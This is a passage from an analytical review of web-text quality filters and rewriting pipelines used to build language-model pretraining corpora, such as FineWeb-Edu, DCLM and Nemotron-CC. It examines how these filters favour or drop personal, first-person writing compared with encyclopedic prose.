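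Other roles that lost many pages have little to do with personal writing. The GPT-3 replica put 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages in its bottom tenth. It put 34% of essayists' pages, 34% of historians' and 38% of correspondents' in its top tenth. Essayists often write in the first person, so this filter seems to keep first-person writing if it resembles published prose.

These gaps were wider among pages that used more of their occupation's vocabulary. Lucy and colleagues compared all of a role's pages with those that used more of its characteristic words than average. The pages with more of these words scored even higher in the favored roles, but no higher, and sometimes lower, in the lowest-scoring roles. A quilter who writes in detail about piecing and batting may therefore score no higher than one who only posts holiday greetings.

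All five filters based on a reference corpus also gave lower scores to pages from people in occupations that survey respondents rated as less prestigious. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige explains at most about 5% of the variation between roles. The Gopher rules had no significant relationship with prestige, but they removed more pages from people in lower-paid occupations.

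The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites this study as evidence that quality filters often exclude communities and topics. The results for roles and topics support that claim, but the study doesn't show that individuals fare worse than institutions.

### Individuals, insiders and salespeople

An individual with a website isn't necessarily writing as an insider of a group that researchers might want to understand. After "member", individuals most often called themselves artists, directors, designers and photographers, and about 81,000 called themselves realtors. Many of these people use their sites to find clients. The study counts both a realtor's page of houses for sale and a diary as individuals' pages.

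A few of the roles identify members of a group, such as atheists. The GPT-3 replica put 32% of the pages from self-described atheists' sites in its top tenth, and the Reddit-based filter put 31% there, about three times the rate for all pages. The Gopher rules removed only 16% of these pages. These filters therefore favor at least one group's members, although a random page from an atheist's site may have nothing to do with atheism.

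Some organizations' pages are also insider accounts. A Deaf club or a patients' association counts as an organization even if its members write the whole page. The filter for cited pages, which was the least favorable to individuals, ranked 23% of pages in the "club, members" topic in its top tenth. It might therefore keep many accounts that members of a group write as "we" while dropping those they write as "I".

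The random page may not be in the first person or even by the site's owner. In the dataset's documentation, Lucy and colleagues describe these pages as text "created or curated" by the people and organizations behind the sites. A blogger's random page could be a guest post, a list of links or a privacy notice. The study doesn't report how many pages use "I".

The about pages would allow a much better test of grammatical person. Some people introduce themselves as "I", while others write about themselves in the third person, as in "Maria is an award-winning potter". Both kinds of page have the same purpose, so running the filters on them would show how much the pronoun matters when little else changes. Researchers could do this now, because Lucy and colleagues have released the pages and their replicas of the filters.

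Sales pages on organizational websites make individuals' pages look better by comparison. A filter could score a patient's blog above a clinic's price list but below a hospital's article about the disease. Comparing pages within a topic doesn't fully solve this problem, since one health topic may include all three. The study therefore shows that individuals' pages score higher than the average organization's page, but not that first-person accounts score higher than well-written third-person accounts of the same people.

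The figures are also based on websites rather than amounts of text. Each site contributed one random page, so a blog with 2,000 posts counts the same as a shop with five pages. The study misses people who write only in forums or on social media, since they usually have no site with an about page.

### Race and gender

Lucy and colleagues didn't measure race or gender, because about pages seldom state them and guessing could mislabel people. *Data Caricatures* partly fills this gap. It found that most of the 16 filters it tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, especially when the latter came from social media or song lyrics. This is consistent with the advantage for individuals in AboutMe, since a filter can favor individuals in general while penalizing those who write in a particular dialect.

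The dialect model behind the earlier audit of C4 also works poorly on web pages. *Data Caricatures* used it to find texts in C4, then asked three native speakers of African American Language to read a sample. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the model rated 50–60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Some texts that resembled the dialect were outsiders' imitations, posted by companies' social media accounts. The audit found that C4's word list removed 42% of African American English pages, but many of the pages it counted as African American English were therefore probably not in the dialect.

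The evidence on gender is weaker still, because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the well-known people named in a text, not its authors.

### Filters in sequence

Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, so their results can't be multiplied to predict the effect of several filters in a row. If one filter has already removed most of the shops, the next has fewer bad sales pages to reject, and individuals may lose the advantage they had over organizations in the full pool. The remaining choice could be mainly between good blogs and good articles.

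This matters for recent pipelines such as the one behind the DCLM corpus. As Mohri and colleagues describe it, an English filter, the Gopher rules and similar checks first reduce the crawl to 13% of its original tokens, and deduplication and a quality classifier then cut it to 2.1%. The classifier therefore chooses among pages that have already passed the rules, most of them presumably in full English sentences. AboutMe can't show whether individuals still have an advantage at that stage.

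## FineWeb-Edu and DCLM: two classifiers on the same web pages

*AboutMe* does not show what happens to personal writing after rules and deduplication have cleaned up a crawl. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) ran two classifiers on text already cleaned this way. One came from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of pages that would be useful in school lessons, and the other from DCLM, a corpus of pages that resemble helpful answers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cut personal blogs' share of the text by almost 30%, while DCLM's raised it by 14%. Many open corpora of 2025 and 2026 use one of these classifiers or a close copy.

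### How FineWeb-Edu's classifier works

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web corpus from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Rating every page in FineWeb with a large language model would have been very expensive, so the developers used one to rate a sample of pages and then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings.

*The FineWeb Datasets* describes how FineWeb-Edu's developers drew 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot and had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate each page's educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt lists five criteria, each worth one point, and requires a short justification before the total. They aimed it at schoolchildren's level so that the model wouldn't favor highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

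Next, an embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. The developers fitted a linear regression that predicts Llama's rating from those numbers, using 410,000 of the pages for training and 50,000 for testing. They rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or higher. At that cutoff, the small model had an F1 of 82% against Llama's ratings. The pages kept contain 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

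The developers chose the cutoff by training models on the pages that different cutoffs kept. A cutoff of 3 gave the best balance between scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and scores on other tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu correctly answered 37% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 33% for a model trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

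### Two invented pages on deafness

None of the five criteria mentions grammatical person or asks who wrote the page. To see how they could still disfavor a first-person account, consider two short pages invented for this purpose. The first is from a memoir:

> I was nine when I gave up pretending to hear Mrs. Kerr. I could read her lips while she faced us, but she talked to the blackboard, so I copied from Ruth. That summer I met other Deaf children at camp, learned to sign, and found out that I was funny.

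The second is from an encyclopedia:

> Deafness is a partial or complete loss of hearing. Conductive hearing loss occurs when sound cannot reach the inner ear. Sensorineural hearing loss results from damage to the inner ear or the auditory nerve. Many deaf people use sign languages, which have their own grammar.

The table applies the criteria to both. The points are an illustration, not the output of Llama or of the classifier.

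| One point if the page | Memoir | Encyclopedia entry |
|---|---|---|
| Has some basic information on an educational topic | Yes, it mentions lip-reading and signing | Yes |
| Deals with educational matters, even if superficially or in a muddle | Arguable | Yes |
| Coherently introduces key ideas from the school curriculum | No | Yes, how the ear works |
| Resembles a textbook chapter or a full tutorial | No | No, it is too short |
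| Is outstanding teaching material throughout | No | No |
| **Total** | **1 or 2, so removed** | **3, so kept** |

The memoir has information that the entry lacks, such as how a pupil hides that she has missed the lesson and what it meant to her to meet other people who sign. But no school curriculum includes this, so it earns few points. The same writer could probably pass with a first-person lesson on how her hearing aid works, while a third-person obituary of a Deaf club's founder would probably fail. Under these criteria, the memoir scores low because it reports a life without teaching a school subject, which is more common in first-person accounts than in encyclopedia entries.

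### How DCLM's classifier works

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is a testbed for comparing training data. Participants select text from a shared pool, train a model on it by a fixed recipe, and run the model on 53 tests. The pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl's archives up to 2022. The organizers also built a corpus, DCLM-Baseline, which later developers have widely reused.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that uses fastText, a simple software tool, to score a page by its words and pairs of neighboring words. The researchers trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with model answers, and from high-scoring posts in "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum for simple explanations. The other half were random web pages that had already passed a set of rules. The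 researchers kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

DCLM chose these positive examples after comparing them with older reference corpora, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring tenth of pages for each option. The "core" score in the table averages 22 tests, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%.

| Positive examples | Core score | MMLU |
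|---|---|---|
| Instructions and simple explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Wikipedia was therefore a mediocre standard even by the measure developers care about most. In smaller experiments, a perplexity filter similar to CCNet's also did slightly worse than the new classifier (29.0 against 30.2). Keeping the top fifth of pages by PageRank did worse than not selecting pages at all (26.1 against 27.5). These results gave developers a practical reason to stop using Wikipedia as the standard and to stop selecting pages by links, regardless of how either affects personal writing.

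The posts from "Explain Like I'm Five" may explain why DCLM's classifier rates blogs more favorably. People write them in informal English for strangers, often with comparisons from daily life. A Deaf blogger's post on why lip-reading is so tiring would use many of the same words. The invented memoir, which tells a story without explaining anything, would probably score lower than the blog post, though perhaps higher than a school's press release.

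### Sorting the pool by format

To see how the two quality classifiers treat different kinds of page, Wettig and colleagues first labeled pages by topic and format, with 24 categories of each. They used a large Llama model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, to label 100,000 pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. The large model gave its chosen format a probability of at least 75% on 79% of the pages, and on those pages the small format classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time. The lowest agreement for any one format was 80.5%.

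Several of the formats bear on the question of first-person and third-person accounts.

| Format | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Personal blog | Writing by an individual, typically about personal experiences and opinions |
| Comment section | Forums and comment threads with several posts, including Reddit |
| User review | Reviews that users post on sites such as Yelp |
| Personal "about" page | A self-description or profile on a personal or hobby site |
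| Nonfiction writing | Essays, memoirs, profiles, editorials and obituaries by professional writers |
| Knowledge article | Neutral, objective text from a moderated site such as Wikipedia or another reputable source |
| Academic writing | Research papers, abstracts, theses and literature reviews |

Whether an account belongs in the first or fifth row depends on the writer's profession. If a journalist and a plumber each publish an account of going deaf, the journalist's is classed as nonfiction writing and the plumber's as a personal blog. Blogs also include many opinion pieces that don't describe an experience. A knowledge article will almost certainly be in the third person, because the definition requires a neutral style.

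### What each classifier kept

The pool began as 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, which rules and deduplication reduced to 200 billion. Wettig and colleagues scored every page with both classifiers. For each classifier, they took the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the pool. The keep rate for a format is therefore 0.15 times its selection ratio. For blogs under FineWeb-Edu's classifier this gives:

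0.15 × 16.2 / 22.9 ≈ 0.11

The table gives each format's share of the text and the keep rates that follow from it. These rates count tokens, not pages.

| Format | Share of pool | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM | FineWeb-Edu keeps | DCLM keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 9% |
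| Personal "about" page | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% | 5% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 31% | 25% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 54% | 27% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier does roughly what critics of quality filters suspect. With filtering, the first four formats together fell from 34% of the text to 21%, while knowledge articles, academic writing and news articles together rose from 15% to 32%. The ratio of blog tokens to knowledge-article tokens fell from more than six to one in the pool to about one to one in the filtered text.

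DCLM's classifier raised the combined share of the first four formats to 40% and left that of the other three almost unchanged, at about 16%. Among those three, it nearly doubled the share of knowledge articles but cut news articles from 9.0% to 3.9%. A token from a knowledge article was 1.7 times as likely to survive as one from a blog, which was 2.6 times as likely to survive as one from a news article. Much of what journalists write about groups they don't belong to is news, so DCLM's classifier may remove more of these outsider accounts than FineWeb-Edu's, which left news at 6.7%.

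Part of the blogs' gain under DCLM comes from the removal of commercial pages, as it did in *AboutMe*. Product pages, lists of links and spam made up 21.6% of the pool and 5.8% of what DCLM's classifier kept. With those pages excluded, blogs went from 29.2% before filtering to 27.6% after. So the classifier keeps blogs at about the same rate as other prose, although it still keeps comment sections at a higher rate. Excluding the same pages barely changes the result for FineWeb-Edu, where blogs still drop from 29.2% to 18.0%.

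First-person writing by professionals did well under both classifiers. FineWeb-Edu kept nonfiction writing, which includes memoirs and personal essays, at about three times the rate of blogs. It isn't clear how much memoirs benefited, since the format also includes profiles and obituaries, which are mostly in the third person. Interviews and other transcripts, in which people answer questions about themselves, fell from 2.5% to 1.7% under FineWeb-Edu and doubled to 5.1% under DCLM.

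Both classifiers removed most personal "about" pages, which are among the clearest examples of people describing themselves on the web. Of 50 such pages of equal length, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would keep about one and DCLM's about three. Many of these pages are probably short and say little beyond a name, a job and a town.

FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of its pool and DCLM kept 10%, so both cutoffs were stricter than the 15% budget. Blogs' keep rates in the published corpora are therefore probably lower than the ones above. Their selection ratios could rise or fall, as they did in *AboutMe*.

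### How well FineWeb-Edu covers informal writing

Hugging Face, which developed FineWeb-Edu, compared how well models trained on that dataset and on FineWeb predict text from other sources, measured by perplexity, where lower is better. On a sample of Reddit, perplexity was 23.8 for the FineWeb model and 29.9 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On academic papers, it was 12.2 for the FineWeb model and 10.2 for the FineWeb-Edu model.

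Perplexity rose as much on a general sample of Common Crawl, which is full of shops and news sites, as it did on Reddit. The Common Crawl figure went from 14.5 to 18.3. The FineWeb-Edu model was worse at most web text, so the Reddit result doesn't by itself show that educational filtering removes the way ordinary people write. The increase was larger on tweets, where perplexity roughly doubled for White-aligned English, from 99 to 192, and more than doubled for African American English, from 247 to 575.

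### Is it format, or topic?

As with the school newspapers, topic could explain much of the difference. FineWeb-Edu's selection ratio for "Social Life", the topic for family, friends and relationships, was 0.3. The ratios for fashion, entertainment and sports were 0.2 or less, compared with 3.8 for science and technology and 4.0 for history. DCLM's ratio for "Social Life" was 0.9, which fits the fact that it filters out blogs less heavily.

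A rough calculation shows how far topic could go. Eleven of the 24 topics have ratios of 0.5 or less under FineWeb-Edu's classifier. They hold 49% of the pool and have a combined ratio of 0.32, against 1.66 for the other thirteen. If the classifier responded only to which of these two sets a page belonged to, blogs would end up with their actual ratio of 0.71 when the share *x* of blog text in the disfavored set satisfies:

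0.32*x* + 1.66(1 − *x*) = 0.71, so *x* ≈ 0.71

Topic could explain the whole loss if 71% of blog text fell under those eleven topics, compared with 49% of all text. That is conceivable, since blogs are full of holidays, hobbies and family news. But Wettig and colleagues found little overlap between topic and format in the pool as a whole, about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This makes such a large difference less likely, so format or style probably accounts for some of the loss too.

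Topic can't fully explain the gain for knowledge articles. Their ratio was 4.2, and no topic had a ratio above 4.0, so a filter that looked only at topics would have favored them slightly less than FineWeb-Edu's classifier did, whatever their mix of topics. Their style or structure must also have mattered. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) similarly found that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its educational score.

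The topic ratios also don't show changes within a subject. Health pages more than doubled their share under FineWeb-Edu's classifier, from 6.5% to 14.3%, but the share of patients' accounts may not have grown. Hugging Face's developers looked at which words tend to appear in documents that mention "woman". These included "love", "dating" and "police" in FineWeb, and "pregnancy", "cancer" and "mother" in FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu words could come from a patient's diary or a hospital leaflet, but the leaflet is more likely given the keep rates for blogs and knowledge articles.

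A table of keep rates for every pair of topic and format would do much to settle this. For example, it would show whether blogs about health are kept less often than knowledge articles about health. Wettig and colleagues have released the pool with their labels, so other researchers could produce this table.

### Choices within a format

Even a filter that leaves the share of blogs unchanged can change which blogs a corpus contains. To find out how much of each classifier's benefit came from its preferences among topics and formats, Wettig and colleagues built imitation corpora. They drew pages at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats that the classifier had produced, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on them. (They also tuned mixtures to particular benchmarks.)

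The imitation achieved 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's improvement on the average of nine tests, but only 35% of the DCLM classifier's. Most of the DCLM classifier's improvement therefore comes from picking certain pages over others of the same topic and format.

The models' perplexity on held-out pages from the pool supports the same conclusion. It was 12.1 for a model trained on unfiltered text, 12.5 for one trained on the imitation of DCLM and 14.0 for one trained on DCLM's actual selection. Since the imitation had the same share of blogs as DCLM's selection, most of the increase over unfiltered text must come from which pages the classifier chose within each group. The blogs it kept are probably unlike the average blog. Given its positive examples, it may favor advice and explanation, keeping a post called "What I wish I'd known about hearing aids" more often than an account of a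 bad week. Wettig and colleagues' format labels can't show this, because both posts are personal blogs.

Length could also matter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examined a classifier whose positive examples came from OpenOrca, another collection of instructions and answers, and found that it tended to score shorter texts higher. If DCLM's classifier does the same, brief posts may benefit from their length. The replica of GPT-3's filter, by contrast, scored longer articles higher.

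### Filters in current corpora

Later developers have mostly kept these two designs and changed the details. Dolma 3, the corpus that *Olmo 3* describes, combines a classifier of DCLM's type with Wettig and colleagues' 24 topics, but does not use their format labels. Ranking pages within each topic probably helped blogs about family life, while the extra weight on science and software worked against them. Without format labels, nobody can tell directly how blogs fared overall.

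The Olmo developers also used personal writing in altered form. For a later training stage, they had GPT-4o mini turn posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9% of that stage's 100 billion tokens. This process can preserve a commenter's knowledge but will keep little of the commenter's own way of telling it. Another 5% came from Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus that includes questions and answers generated by a language model. Li and colleagues list Nemotron-CC among the projects that built on DCLM's benchmark or methods.

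Some developers apply both classifiers in sequence. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes web data that had passed DCLM's filter and then had to score above 2.75 on FineWeb-Edu's scale, or above 3.2 in a later stage. If each classifier keeps 15% of the pool and the two choose independently within each format, Wettig and colleagues' figures imply that blogs would make up roughly 14% of the text that passes both, and knowledge articles roughly 22%. FineWeb-Edu's filter would still remove many of the blogs that DCLM's filter keeps.

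Both designs have also spread to other languages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic model, describes a fastText quality classifier and an educational classifier. For the educational one, Qwen2.5-72B rated 100,000 web pages from 0 to 5. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on many languages at once in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. Their positive examples include exam questions, instructions, chatbot conversations and text derived from Wikipedia. For negative examples they used random web pages, which they assume to be mostly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise".

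This assumption puts diaries in the same class as cookie notices. The classifier may still keep diaries, since DCLM also used random web pages as negative examples and its classifier kept blogs at a slightly higher rate than average. But Turki and colleagues' positive examples contain more formal text than DCLM's, and what their classifiers learn in one language carries over to others. One trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as a classifier trained on French did, with a correlation of 0.88. If such a classifier gives informal writing lower scores, it could do so even in languages it wasn't trained on.

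Filters for specialist corpora can favor even more formal language. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapted FineWeb-Edu's criteria to medical education for a French medical corpus, and also measured the fraction of each page's characters that belong to medical terms. Requiring this fraction to be at least a tenth worked better than using the educational score alone, and combining the two worked best. The models are meant for tasks such as finding the names of diseases and drugs in clinical notes, so the choice makes sense. But a patient who writes that she "couldn't hold a cup" has used no medical terms, while a doctor's note on the same symptom might contain little else.

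Huang and colleagues label pages by medical subfield, such as cardiology or nutrition, so their labels don't distinguish pages written by patients from pages written by doctors. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses Wettig and colleagues' formats, which include personal blogs and "about" pages, and compares their distribution in Romanian and English text. Developers who filter with either classifier could publish counts of these formats before and after filtering, since the labeling software for English is already public.

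## The same pages rewritten in Wikipedia style

Blogs and encyclopedia articles differ in subject as well as style, so counting how many of each survive a filter can't show how much style matters. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz tried to isolate style by having a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length.

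Three classifiers then scored both versions for educational value on a scale from about 0 to 5. One was FineWeb-Edu's. NVIDIA trained the other two in much the same way, but with ratings from different language models (Mixtral and Nemotron).

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
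| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Just over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract puts FineWeb-Edu's figure at about 7%, but the 6% in the table comes from its results section.

The average page gained only 0.3 to 0.4 points and stayed far below the usual cutoff of 3. But at that cutoff, FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text. If it keeps a similar share of pages, admitting another 6% of pages would enlarge the selection by about two-thirds.

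Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject domains, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the rewritten pages a higher average score than the originals in every domain. In "Books and Literature", nearly three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median original. The agreement between the three classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them use the same embedding model to represent a page.

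A rewritten page may deserve a higher score, because FineWeb-Edu's rating criteria reward coherent, well-organized writing, and a tidied page may be easier to teach from. However, the rewriting model was instructed not to add information, so a page that had nothing to teach before the rewrite should still have had nothing to teach afterwards.

The ratings used to train the classifiers may also be too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most, with equal numbers at each level of a Llama model's ratings. Master's students, three to a page, rated them by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. High ratings are rare on the web, so a sample with as many 5s as 1s will contain unusually many pages that Llama happened to overrate.

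### What happened to "I"

The rewriting instructions don't mention grammatical person, but the model removed the first person from both first-person pages that the paper prints as samples. One is a review of a chocolate and rose tea, in which the reviewer recounts plucking the chocolate chips out of the filter and dropping them into the cup. In the rewrite, "a user" prepared the tea and "described" it as comforting, under a heading about the preparation of a notable cup of tea. The score rose from 0.52 to 2.76. With FineWeb-Edu's rounding, the original would fail and the rewrite would pass.

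The other sample, which includes "lol" and a smiley, is a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku. The model rewrote it as a report that "the author expresses their enjoyment of writing haiku", and the score rose from −0.04 to 1.79. Neither rewrite teaches a school subject better than its original did.

A third sample, an advertisement for a classroom worksheet on binary code, had almost no first person to remove. Its score barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15, even though the model added a heading and a list of credits. This doesn't establish that removing "I" explains the other two gains, because the worksheet was already near the top of the scale and these are only three samples, chosen for print.

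The rewriting changed more than grammatical person. In the tea review, it removed "I" but also added a heading, formal vocabulary and a more orderly structure, any of which could have raised the score. The experiment is good evidence that these classifiers score encyclopedic style higher, but the third person is only one part of that style.

### A test that changes only the person

To isolate grammatical person, a researcher could make four versions of each page. Here is how that might look for a sentence from the invented memoir about deafness:

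| | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| **Diary style** | I was nine when I gave up pretending to hear Mrs. Kerr. | She was nine when she gave up pretending to hear Mrs. Kerr. |
| **Encyclopedia style** | At the age of nine, I ceased to conceal my hearing loss from my teacher. | At the age of nine, she ceased to conceal her hearing loss from her teacher. |

For a page like this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz in effect compared the top left version with the bottom right one. Comparing versions within a row would show the effect of person, and comparing them within a column would show the effect of style. The penalty for "I" might also depend on the style. For example, a classifier could lower the score for "I" in formal prose, where it is less common, but not in a diary.

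The test would need a control, because almost any edit shifts a classifier's score a little. Changing "she" to "he" throughout would show how much the score moves from swapping pronouns alone. Someone would also have to check the edited pages, since a story about two sisters becomes confusing once "I" and "my sister" are both "she".

Gururangan and colleagues estimated a five-point penalty for pronouns in GPT-3's filter by comparing different students' articles. The four-version test would compare versions of the same page, so differences in topic or writing skill couldn't explain the result.

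### Why a classifier doesn't simply imitate its reference corpus

One might expect the classifiers used for GPT-3, LLaMA and DCLM to select whatever looks most like their reference corpus. Thiziri Nait Saada and colleagues show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that this is not quite what happens. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page the score:

score = P(page in reference corpus) / [P(page in reference corpus) + P(page in pool)]

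A page scores well if it is much more typical of the reference corpus than of the pool. Suppose chatty first-person explanations make up 20% of a reference corpus and 20% of the pool, while formal definitions make up 10% of the reference corpus and 2% of the pool. The chatty explanations score 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. The definitions score 0.10/0.12, or 0.83, although they are half as common as the chatty explanations in the reference corpus. Adding personal writing to a reference corpus may therefore do little to raise the scores of blogs, because the pool already contains so many of them.

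Saada and colleagues found signs of this in trained models. Using several reference corpora, including DCLM's mix of instructions and simple explanations, they trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring selections of web text. As the selections shrank, the models generally got better at school science questions. But beyond a certain point they got worse at predicting the reference corpus itself, except when that corpus was the science questions. When the researchers divided one reference corpus into ten bands by score, stricter filtering hurt predictions most in the lowest band, which held the texts most like ordinary web pages.

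They also asked whether training on high-scoring pages helps a model predict low-scoring ones. This is possible in principle, because when they shuffled the words in some documents, models trained on cleaner mixtures usually predicted the messier mixtures better than models trained on those messier mixtures. They found no such pattern for pages ranked by a quality classifier, and concluded that the classifier's scores reflect something closer to similarity of style or subject. If a filter removes most diaries, a developer can't assume that higher-scoring text will teach the model to predict diaries as well as the diaries would have.

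This work doesn't explain the rewriting result, because FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts ratings and doesn't learn from a reference corpus.

### How developers came to rewrite web pages

Developers also rewrite pages to make training text, usually after the quality filter has scored them. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase passages from C4 in several styles, including "high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones. They then trained new models on equal parts original and rewritten text, keeping the originals so the models could still handle typos and clumsy prose. Training was about three times as fast, and average accuracy on 13 sets of questions rose by about two percentage points.

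One of their samples is a recipe for turkey burgers. The cook says "I LOVE tomatoes" but has left them off because they can get in the way of other flavors. In the Wikipedia-style version, tomatoes can be added but may overpower other flavors. The tea drinker was still mentioned as "a user", but this version leaves out the cook and turns one person's taste into a general statement about tomatoes. It also adds cooking times that aren't in the original. Rewriting doesn't always remove the first person, though, and a fashion column in the same set still uses "we" afterwards.

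### Which pages NVIDIA rewrote

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied the method to trillions of tokens in *Nemotron-CC*. They sorted Common Crawl text into five quality levels and had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite pages from the top and bottom levels. They lacked the time and computing power to rewrite the middle levels.

| Quality level | Original text, billions of tokens | Rewritten text, billions of tokens |
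|---|---|---|
| High | 553 | 373 in Wikipedia style, 500 with questions and answers, 158 condensed, 304 as extracted knowledge, 203 as lists of facts |
| Medium-high to medium-low | 3,421 | None |
| Low | 402 | 336 in Wikipedia style |

Rewritten text makes up 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens, or 30%. The Wikipedia-style versions alone account for about 11%.

The other styles treat personal writing differently. The question-and-answer version keeps the original passage and adds questions after it, so a diarist's own words survive. The instructions for the extracted-knowledge version were to focus on fields such as science, law and history and ignore anything without useful facts, so a page about a bad week at home might leave nothing to extract.

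Some of the pages that NVIDIA rewrote are probably diaries, even at the high level. A page reached that level if any one of three classifiers, including DCLM's, ranked it in roughly the top 5%. When Su and colleagues examined the pages DCLM's classifier selected from a single crawl, LiveJournal was the third most common site, with 36,521 pages. It wasn't among the 20 most common sites in the pages FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected. A LiveJournal post at the high level would appear in the corpus in its author's words, along with several impersonal versions.

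A low-scoring post is more likely to lose its original voice. In one experiment, Su and colleagues replaced low-quality pages with Wikipedia-style versions, and the trained model's average score on ten tests rose from 52.5 to 54.0. A developer who did the same would train on some first-person accounts only as paraphrases. But NVIDIA's own longer training run, of 15 trillion tokens, used only text of medium quality or better, so it left out both the original and rewritten versions of low-scoring posts.

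Nobody knows how faithful the rewrites are, because Su and colleagues didn't check them against the originals. They name invented facts and a loss of diversity as risks. The Wikipedia-style versions in Nemotron-CC are also shorter, with about 17% fewer tokens than the pages they came from. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), pages rewritten as Wikipedia articles averaged 708 tokens, against 1,243 for the average original, although a cap of 1,024 tokens forced some of the shortening. A summary of someone's illness can keep the diagnosis and dates but drop most of what the person felt about them.

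### How much recent training text is rewritten

The practice has grown since 2024. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA extended rewriting to pages of medium-high quality, which produced another 2.1 trillion tokens, and again left low-quality pages out of training. The company also used a model to translate foreign-language web pages into English, and found that its quality classifiers gave high scores to some "uninformative" pages, such as advertisements and daily conversations. It removed about a tenth of the tokens in the translated collection before release.

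Other companies rewrite on a similar scale or reuse NVIDIA's text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix for which a data company generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, or about a third of the mix if all of it was used. The company started from high-quality pages and, among other methods, turned them into questions and answers and gave them a more instructive tone. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of which came from NVIDIA's collections. These include code and mathematics as well as later versions of Nemotron-CC, so the rewritten share must be lower than 70%.

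Much of this text is no longer in Wikipedia style, and test scores give developers little reason to go back to it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared rewriting instructions by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on text that was half rewritten and half original. The table gives the models' average scores on 12 tests.

| Training text | Average score |
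|---|---|
| Rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.3 |
| Rewritten as tables | 14.8 |
| Passages with questions and answers | 14.6 |
| DCLM, not rewritten | 13.8 |
| Rewritten in the original author's voice | 13.7 |
| Rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.1 |

Rewrites that kept the author's voice scored slightly higher than those imitating Wikipedia, and their score rose to 14.6 with a larger rewriting model. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by up to about half a point, so the smaller gaps mean little. The formats that did best are even further from a personal account than an encyclopedia article. One of them, the mathematics problem, might turn the tea review into a question about how much tea to use for 10 ounces of water if the packet recommends a teaspoon for 12.

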